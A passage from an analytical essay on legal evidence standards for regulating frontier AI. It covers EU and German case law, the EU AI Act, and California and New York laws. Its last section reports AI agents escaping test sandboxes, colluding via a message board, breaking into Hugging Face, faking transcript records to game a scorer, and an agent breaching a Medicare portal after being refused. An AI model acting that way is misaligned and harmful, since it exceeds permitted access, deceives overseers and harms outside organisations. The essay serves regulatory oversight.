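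Courts can also use the precautionary principle to overturn a product's approval. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2020) treats the principle as an inner limit on the discretion of the EU institutions. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller. The Commission had not properly assessed studies of a possible link with Parkinson's disease, and a field study in Guatemala had found a worker exposed to more than the permitted level. American courts have often deferred to agencies that predict little harm, as in *Baltimore Gas* and *Prometheus*. An EU regulator that approved an AI model without addressing serious evidence of danger might not get the same deference.

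### When a statute asks for more

In 1998 the Commission authorised the sale of MON 810, a genetically modified maize. In 2013 Italy asked it to prohibit cultivation as an emergency measure and submitted studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency but asked the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, to examine the studies. Italy imposed its own ban in July without waiting for the answer. In September the Authority reported that the studies contained no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures.

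Italy prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers for growing the maize anyway. They argued that the ban was illegal, and the Italian court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether a country could base such a ban on the precautionary principle alone.

The EU's general food law allows provisional measures when officials have identified "the possibility of harmful effects on health" but scientific uncertainty persists. The regulation on genetically modified food allows emergency measures only when it is "evident" that an authorised product is likely to constitute a serious risk to health or the environment. In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Italy had to meet the second, stricter test. The court said the precautionary principle could help it interpret that test but could not relax it.

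To meet the stricter test, a government needs new evidence, based on reliable scientific data, of a significant risk that clearly jeopardises health or the environment. It also needs as complete a risk assessment as possible. The court explained that the regulation covers products that have already passed a safety assessment, whereas the general food law also covers food that has never needed authorisation.

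This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because virginiamycin was an authorised product too. Part of the difference lies in the wording of the law on feed additives, which let the EU confine an antibiotic to medical use for "serious reasons" concerning health and did not require an evident risk. Who was acting also mattered. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) attributes the result in *Fidenato* to pre-emption, where EU rules leave member states little room for their own once the EU has authorised a product. In the antibiotics case, the EU was changing its own decision.

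Although Italy lost on this point, the court held that a member state could impose emergency measures after the Commission declined to act, and keep them until the EU reached a decision, if it met the statutory conditions. Since 2015 another EU law has let countries restrict the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, which require no evidence of a health risk.

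If a future AI law required a licence before release and allowed emergency suspension only when a serious risk was "evident", then under *Fidenato* a regulator could not suspend a licensed model by repeating doubts it had already considered when granting the licence. An incident could count as new evidence, but the regulator might not need one, because a newly discovered way to bypass the model's safeguards could also count. The EU's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models, so the reason for protecting products that have passed a safety assessment would apply less strongly to them.

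### Predicting what a merger will do

When two large companies want to merge, the Commission has to predict how the market would develop with and without the merger. In 2001 it prohibited Tetra Laval from acquiring Sidel, a French maker of machines that make plastic bottles. Tetra Laval's Tetra Pak business dominated the market for cartons that keep milk and juice fresh. The merger would not directly remove a competitor from that market, but the Commission feared that Tetra would use its power over carton customers to make them buy Sidel's machines, for example through tied sales or loyalty rebates. It predicted that Sidel would become dominant by 2005.

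For this prediction to come true, Tetra needed both the ability and the incentive to put pressure on its customers, enough of them had to give in, and Sidel's competitors had to lose so much business that they could no longer restrain it. As with the hospital estimate, the whole prediction was less likely than any one of its steps.

The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had raised the standard of proof by demanding "convincing" evidence. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005). As the Washington Legal Foundation (2005) reported, the court held that "convincing" merely described what evidence is supposed to do.

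The Court of Justice said that past events often leave plenty of evidence about their causes, whereas a prediction concerns events that are more or less likely to occur. The Commission therefore had to take great care, consider various chains of cause and effect, and determine which were most likely. In a merger like Tetra's, those chains were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", so the quality of the evidence was particularly important.

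In *Tetra Laval*, the Commission had some discretion on economic questions, but the judges still had to check whether its evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it left out anything relevant, and whether it could support the conclusion. The difficulty of the prediction was a reason to check it more carefully. This is closer scrutiny than American judges called for in *Baltimore Gas*, where they said courts should defer most to predictions at the frontiers of science.

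The Commission had to consider that Tetra might be deterred because some of the feared conduct was illegal. But the court did not require it to estimate, for every merger, how likely each country's authorities were to detect such conduct and how large the fines would be, because it considered that exercise too speculative. Similarly, an AI regulator should consider that the police may catch an attacker, but it would gain little from estimating the prison sentence in each of 30 countries.

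In 2016 the Commission blocked a merger between Three and O2, two of the four mobile network operators in the United Kingdom. The General Court annulled this decision in 2020 and required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition. The law firm VBB places this standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". Another firm, Krogerus (2023), writes that the General Court worried that a lower standard would lead the Commission to systematically prohibit mergers between competitors in markets with a few large companies.

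The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in CK Telecoms (2023) and sent the case back. The Commission only had to show that significant harm to competition was more likely than not. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court must rule once more* (2023), the Commission does not have to meet "a particularly high standard of proof" because its analysis concerns the future. The same standard applies whether the Commission wants to block or allow a merger, and Krogerus adds that it applies to every theory of how a merger might cause harm.

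In *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms*, Ibañez Colomo argues that the *CK Telecoms* judgment does not depart from *Tetra Laval*, although the earlier judgment might seem to make complex predictions harder to prove and the later one easier. He seems to be right. The required probability stays just above 50 percent, but the Commission needs better evidence to reach it when the chain of events is long or unusual. Lord Hoffmann made the same point when he said that it takes more cogent evidence to show that an animal seen in Regent's Park was probably a lioness than to show that it was probably a dog.

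### How closely German judges check predictions

The German Federal Constitutional Court can overturn statutes, so it has had to decide how far to second-guess the predictions of an elected parliament. Its Kalkar decision of 1978 concerned a fast breeder reactor near the Dutch border. Fast breeders are nuclear reactors that produce more fuel than they use. A farmer who lived nearby had challenged the construction licence, and a lower court doubted whether the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed such reactors, was constitutional.

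The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that demanding absolute safety would ignore the limits of human knowledge and make it almost impossible to license any technology. The Act allowed a licence only if, according to the current state of science and technology, serious damage was practically ruled out. Any uncertainty beyond this limit of "practical reason" was a residual risk that everyone had to bear. The court did not quantify this limit.

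The judges also wrote that a legislature would usually estimate future damage from how often similar events had happened in the past, but had to rely on simulations if there was too little experience. This is a useful answer to anyone who rejects an AI risk estimate simply because it comes from a laboratory. But the judges also described all knowledge from experience as provisional, and held that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if new developments undermined it.

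Residual risk is narrower than the phrase might suggest, because it covers only harm that is practically excluded. An AI company could not use it to excuse a well-supported 5 percent chance of a hospital shutdown, but could use it against a critic who wanted to ban every model because some unknown danger might remain.

The Co-determination decision of 1979 was about whether the state had restricted companies too much, rather than whether it had protected people enough, as in Kalkar. A 1976 law gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, but the chair had a casting vote, and shareholders could choose the chair if the two sides disagreed. Companies and employers' associations predicted that the law would paralyse decisions and upset the balance between employers and unions, while Parliament expected the two sides to cooperate.

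The court said that parliament can pass a law despite uncertainty about its effects, but that judges can still review parliament's prediction of those effects. It identified three levels of scrutiny in its earlier cases. At the lightest, judges ask only whether the prediction is obviously wrong. At the middle level they ask whether it is justifiable, and at the strictest they examine its substance in detail. The level depends on the subject, how reliably the effects can be predicted, and the importance of the interests at stake.

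The court applied the middle level of review to the 1976 law. Parliament had to estimate the law's effects as reliably as it could from the sources available. It had done so, partly by drawing on an expert commission's study of earlier forms of co-determination, and the court upheld the law. If the prediction later proved wrong, parliament would have to correct the law.

The court's 1958 decision on pharmacies is an example of the strictest review. Bavaria had refused a licence for a new pharmacy because it feared that too many pharmacies would compete so fiercely that they would neglect safety. The judges examined this prediction themselves, considered the experience of countries without such limits, and rejected it. A German law that banned a type of AI model would restrict companies' freedom to do business, but it might also protect lives. Because there would be important interests on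 both sides, their importance would not settle how closely judges should check the prediction behind the law.

### Which test suits a rare catastrophe

The Commission must show in merger cases that harm is probable, while officials in precaution cases must show that the evidence supports a risk and that the risk is greater than they are willing to accept. The university team's 5 percent estimate for a hospital shutdown fails the merger test, however good the evidence for it. Under the approach in *Pfizer*, a regulator could act on the same estimate if it had sound evidence for each part and had decided that 5 percent was too high for this kind of harm.

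The merger test suits mergers because wrongly blocking one and wrongly allowing one can cause losses of roughly similar size. If the two errors are equally harmful, officials minimise the expected loss by blocking whenever harm is more than 50 percent likely. If wrongly allowing an AI model would be 99 times as harmful as wrongly blocking it, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A competition authority can also act later against a dominant company that abuses its position, but nobody can reverse a mass-casualty attack.

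The precautionary test is therefore better suited to a rare catastrophe. Its main weakness is that courts have set no minimum probability and give officials wide discretion to choose one. A regulator could justify almost any restriction by citing a few respectable studies as evidence of a tiny risk and describing terrible consequences. The method in *Tetra Laval* would help to prevent this. Judges could require the regulator to set out each step from the model to the catastrophe, with evidence for each, without requiring the catastrophe itself to be more likely than not.

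The "more likely than not" standard could still apply to the size of the risk, as it did in the Benzene case. But *Fidenato* suggests that if legislators allowed a restriction only when a catastrophe was itself probable, a regulator could not use the precautionary principle to lower that threshold.

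## What frontier AI laws accept as evidence

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can demand access to a frontier model without suspecting that it is dangerous, but they need a documented concern before they ask its developer to add safeguards. The frontier AI laws of California and New York require less evidence from officials because they give officials less power. These laws mostly require developers to write down their own view of the risks and report certain incidents.

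### Which models the European rules cover

The Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. *Article 3* defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. It sets no minimum for either, so a small chance of a very great harm can count, as it did under Judge Wright's interpretation of "endanger" in *Ethyl*.

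The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Either kind of effect is enough, so the evidence can be an incident that shows an actual effect or a forecast that shows a foreseeable one. The definition sets no threshold for how likely an effect must be to count as reasonably foreseeable.

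Proving systemic risk separately for every model would take too long, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A computing cluster that performs 10¹⁹ of them per second would reach this total in about 12 days. The amount of computation doesn't directly measure harm, and Newsom criticised SB 1047 for relying on a similar threshold, but a developer knows the amount before anyone can test the finished model.

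Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The duty can therefore begin with a forecast, which is unusually easy to make because the developer decides how much computing power to use.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, an arrangement that Justice Stevens refused to read into the workplace safety law in the Benzene case. Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. An argument based on good test results could succeed, but a developer that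 "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability would have trouble.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision.

### The evidence developers must produce

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The required testing produces capability evaluations, but assessing risks also requires predictions.

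The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, developers write scenarios and then build a risk model that traces the steps from their AI model to the harm.

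Developers then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. They can use their own tests, past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts of general trends. The Code accepts a range of percentages or a rating such as "moderate". Two developers could therefore give the same rating when one means a 1 percent chance and the other means 20 percent. An outsider would struggle to notice the disagreement or to check later whether either was right.

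Under the Code, developers also sort their models into tiers by capability and estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. This forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and other people's forecasts. Developers must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, but they do not have to achieve any particular accuracy.

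The Code's requirements for tests are more detailed. They cover whether a test measures what it is supposed to, whether its result applies outside the test, and whether others can reproduce it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. The detailed requirement, however, comes from the Code.

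### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses do not meet this definition, and neither do some events that most people would call serious. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers for two days and staff then restored everything, the disruption might not count as irreversible. The event would still qualify if a patient suffered serious harm.

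The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers only high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. It leaves out the separate reporting duty for frontier models. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by setting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days.

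A company does not have to prove what caused an incident before reporting it. For high-risk systems, whose rules take effect later, the Act requires a report once the provider has found a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, so a report does not establish that AI caused the harm. This threshold is sensible because regulators need to hear about an incident while the logs still exist.

### From a suspicion to a recall

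The Commission can start by asking a developer for documents. It must explain the legal basis and purpose of the request, but it does not need evidence that the developer has done anything wrong.

Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. The panel has to describe the relevant facts and give its reasons. A well-founded forecast, an incident or a worrying test result could meet this standard. A general fear that AI may one day become uncontrollable probably could not, because it is not tied to a particular model or a concrete risk.

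The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under *Article 92*, it can do this if a developer's documents are insufficient to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. A panel alert is one reason to investigate, but an alert is not required. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), as well as the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

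This is more intrusive than the chemical tests in *Chemical Manufacturers Association*, yet the American agency needed a more-than-theoretical basis for suspicion and the Commission apparently does not. The difference is defensible because an evaluation takes some of a developer's time and secrecy but leaves its product on the market, and it often produces the evidence that would justify or rule out a stronger measure.

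The Commission needs more evidence to request safeguards. Article 93 allows such a request if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A "substantiated" concern requires evidence of some quality, but the Commission doesn't have to find that harm is probable. The university team's 5 percent estimate for a hospital shutdown might be enough if the Commission's own evaluation supported it. "Serious" could describe the strength of the concern or the severity of the harm, and no court has yet decided which.

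Under this provision, the Commission can request safeguards only if the concern comes from an evaluation under Article 92. If an AI agent breaks into a company, the Commission can use the incident as a reason to test the model, but it cannot request safeguards based on the incident report alone. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the tests are finished.

The powers described so far require more evidence the stronger they are. But Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the only test there is whether this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Article requires less evidence for a recall than for an extra safeguard. EU courts are unlikely to accept this reading. They require measures to be proportionate, and would probably apply the tests from *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* as well. It would still have been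 better to state the required evidence in the Act.

The Act also lets the Commission settle a case by making a developer's promises binding. A settlement would be faster than a recall, but a court might never examine the evidence, as with the FTC's settlement with Rytr.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it has finished investigating. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" that the developer has infringed the Act (a provisional finding based on first appearances). The Commission therefore needs some evidence of an existing breach as well as a prediction of damage, and cannot use these measures against a developer that has followed every rule.

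### The Commission's first cases

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations during tests.

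According to Mondaq, the Commission required about 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules and what data they had used for training. It sent separate questions about safety, outside testing and monitoring to developers it did not name. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* linked the requests to the summer's incidents and reported that more than 30 companies had received them, which makes the safety inquiry sound larger than it was.

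On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would then depend less on what developers chose to tell it.

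Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the Commission's first questions. On 6 November the Commission sent them more, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty is of limited use when nobody at the company has noticed the incident.

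The Commission received the replies on 24 November. Bloomberg expected formal investigations to begin in December or January, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, and the Commission had imposed no penalty by then. The requests for information are only a preliminary step, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already described them as an investigation.

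A central question for the investigations is whether the companies adequately assessed the risks of their models' capabilities and took the necessary precautions. The break-ins would be evidence about the quality of earlier predictions, but would not be enough to settle the question. The Commission would also need to see what the companies knew beforehand, including any test results they had ignored.

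The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some legal experts think this covers models still being tested. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules do not apply during testing but said they do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

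The official's reading is practical but does not fit the definition easily, because an escape does not put a model on sale. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it also covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. A developer would also find it much harder to invoke the exemption for a model that customers were already using at the time of the test. If the companies win on this point, some of the best-documented incidents of 2026 could fall outside the Act, while a model that has never caused an incident would remain covered because of the computing power used to train it.

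The Commission is also looking beyond individual incidents. On 16 November the AI Office gave its advisory forum an overview of developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The scientific panel met a week later (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

### California's "foreseeable and material" risk

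In May 2025, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee prepared *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, a background paper for a hearing on AI. They described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, but potentially catastrophic or even existential. They contrasted these risks with the concrete harms of software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or bail, and asked how legislators should weigh the two.

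Four months later Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier-model law by Senator Wiener, whose earlier bill he had vetoed. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't require any such incident to have occurred before.

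"Foreseeable" excludes a harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" presumably excludes a trivial chance. Like Anthropic's discussion draft, the law sets numbers for the severity of the harm but not for its probability. It also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer in California therefore has a better chance than the manufacturers in *Ethyl* of arguing successfully that its product added little.

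California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, including how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of how they assess the risks from using models internally. These duties apply even if no incident has occurred, but the developer chooses the tests and draws the conclusions.

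Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns harm that has already happened, such as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. In that case, the developer must establish what the model did and judge what it might do in future.

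Developers might not have to report a break-in like those of 2026 under this definition. If nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and the agent did not deceive its developer, none of the categories clearly applies. California could therefore miss incidents that would help predict worse ones.

SB 53 comes close to setting a standard for honest forecasts. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that carefully estimated a low risk would not break this rule merely because a disaster followed, but it could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it published that estimate while concealing contrary test results. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities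 pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, and they don't have to prove that the danger is real.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". To enforce this, the state would have had to argue about the probability of a disaster that had not happened, and would have faced the same problems as in the Benzene case. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

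Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, which provides for outside audits. Two California measures from September 2026 also concern those who check developers' work. AB 1405 covers the enrolment and conduct of AI auditors, and SB 813 covers independent bodies that assess AI.

Audits are much better suited to checking facts than forecasts. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test 100 times, recorded every result and followed its own framework. If the developer then estimates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the auditor can check the arithmetic and assess whether the assumptions are reasonable, but cannot confirm the figure, so a clean audit could make a weak forecast look better supported than it is.

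### Proposals in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it gives no agency the power to act on evidence.

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. Like the state laws, it identifies these models largely by computing power, so a developer would have to take part even without evidence that its model was dangerous. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

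Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would require the least evidence of danger from regulators, because Congress would already have decided that such systems are too dangerous to build. Regulators would instead have to prove that a system was superintelligent. They could rely on tests of a finished model, but to stop a developer from building a superintelligent one, they would have to forecast what a training run would produce, and the developer would almost certainly dispute the forecast.

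### Triggers and thresholds

| Law or code | Power or duty | Trigger | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission of a model | Compute figure, reached or expected | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| EU AI Act | Exempt a model despite its compute | Test results and other arguments from the developer | "Sufficiently substantiated" |
| EU AI Act | Scientific panel's alert | Test result, incident or forecast | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk |
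| EU AI Act | Evaluate a model for systemic risk | None required | Stated reasons for demanding access |
| EU AI Act | Request safeguards | The Commission's own evaluation | "Serious and substantiated concern" |
| EU AI Act | Restrict or recall a model | None specified | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| EU implementing regulation | Interim ban | Apparent infringement and urgent risk | "Prima facie finding" of infringement |
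| EU AI Act | Report a serious incident | Incident | Specified harm, directly or indirectly caused |
| EU Code of Practice | Estimate when models will reach a new tier | Forecast | Reasons, assumptions and uncertainties |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Compute figure and revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million |
| California SB 53 | Summarise risks from internal use | Developer's own assessment | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
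| California SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | Incident | Specified harm, or deception showing higher risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Report an incident | Incident | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an audit | No incident required | Records an auditor can check |

### When is a forecast good enough?

The Code requires a developer to explain the assumptions behind its forecast, but doesn't specify which period of past data to use, how to choose between competing trends, or how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts must have been. For example, a developer might tell the AI Office that its agents will not reach the next capability tier for two years, because the length of tasks they can complete doubles every seven months. An official who assumes a four-month doubling time would expect them to reach it in a little over a year.

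The Code often refers to "state-of-the-art" methods instead of setting a fixed standard, so its requirements can improve with research without anyone amending the law. This works well only when the best available methods are good. A developer can use the most advanced method for estimating the risk of a biological attack and still produce a very unreliable number.

The laws also do not specify how long a forecast remains valid. A risk assessment written in January may describe a model that has since received new tools or lost a safeguard. Developers must update their frameworks and assessments, but neither the EU's Act nor California's gives officials a rule for discounting old predictions, so officials have to decide how much weight to give them.

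European courts will eventually have to settle some of these questions when a developer challenges a fine or a restriction, and they may borrow the method of *Tetra Laval*. California has less reason to settle them because SB 53 requires developers to publish their assessments and avoid misleading anyone, but doesn't let the state stop a developer from releasing a model after openly predicting a serious risk.

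## What documented AI incidents can and cannot prove

When a regulator receives a report that an AI agent has broken into a company's network, it needs to know whether the break-in happened, whether AI caused it, how often such break-ins happen, and whether they will recur or grow worse. Good logs can usually establish that a break-in happened, and often that AI caused it, but they are much less useful for estimating frequency or predicting what future models will do. Several of the 2026 break-ins are unusually well documented, but even for those the evidence has large gaps.

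### What the records of the July attack show

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. Some agents got out, found one another through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

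Both companies had evidence of the attack, so it almost certainly happened. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials four days later among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, and its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Even without OpenAI's logs, Hugging Face would have had evidence pointing to the same source.

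The finer details are less certain. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned, but most were missing a small part of the agent's activity. In at least 96 of them, agents had faked the record of a command. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to review them. METR caught several errors in these agents' work and expects it missed others.

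These problems cast little doubt on whether the attack happened, but more on claims about motive. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver, though it also discusses the agents' interest in the scorer. The two accounts overlap but suggest slightly different fixes.

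METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI chose the dates it would cover and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have to make the same compromise to get access.

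### An attack that may have involved AI

OpenAI could attribute the July attack to AI because it had the agents' commands and reasoning. The victim of an attack usually has neither.

On 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion and took some of its services offline. Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, reported two days later that the department had confirmed a deliberate attack but had given no details about its source. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled it.

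Other official statements that day were more cautious. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. The government did not name a suspect or the agency that had made the assessment, and it did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

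Speed is fairly weak evidence, because attackers have used automated scripts for decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools are used in 30 of every 100 attacks on government departments, and that 80 percent of the attacks with AI are this fast, compared with 40 percent of the others. Then 24 fast attacks involve AI and 28 do not, so a fast attack has a 46 percent chance of involving AI. That is higher than the 30 percent for all attacks, but short of "more likely than not". British investigators may well have better evidence that they have not published.

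Even if AI was involved, it may not have been necessary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that AI gave attackers no new capabilities. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the same was true here, replacing old software might protect the department more than restricting AI models would. For now, the case is good evidence of a serious cyberattack and a reason to investigate AI's role, but a regulator should not count it as a proven AI incident.

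### Break-ins that outsiders did not notice

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. A statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, so the agent broke in and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but the company did not email the government until 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

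The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Australia that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

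Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but now thought it better to report partial information sooner. Early reports contain more mistakes. For example, the Australian government first suspected that the agent's activity had also affected three other public websites, then decided that the agent had used them normally. A regulator can correct such mistakes later, but it cannot use a report until the company sends it.

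*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six incidents and a new process for reporting them. The Medicare breach was not among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the company puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Giving a victim time to fix a weakness before announcing it makes sense, but it also means the public may hear last about incidents that affected outsiders.

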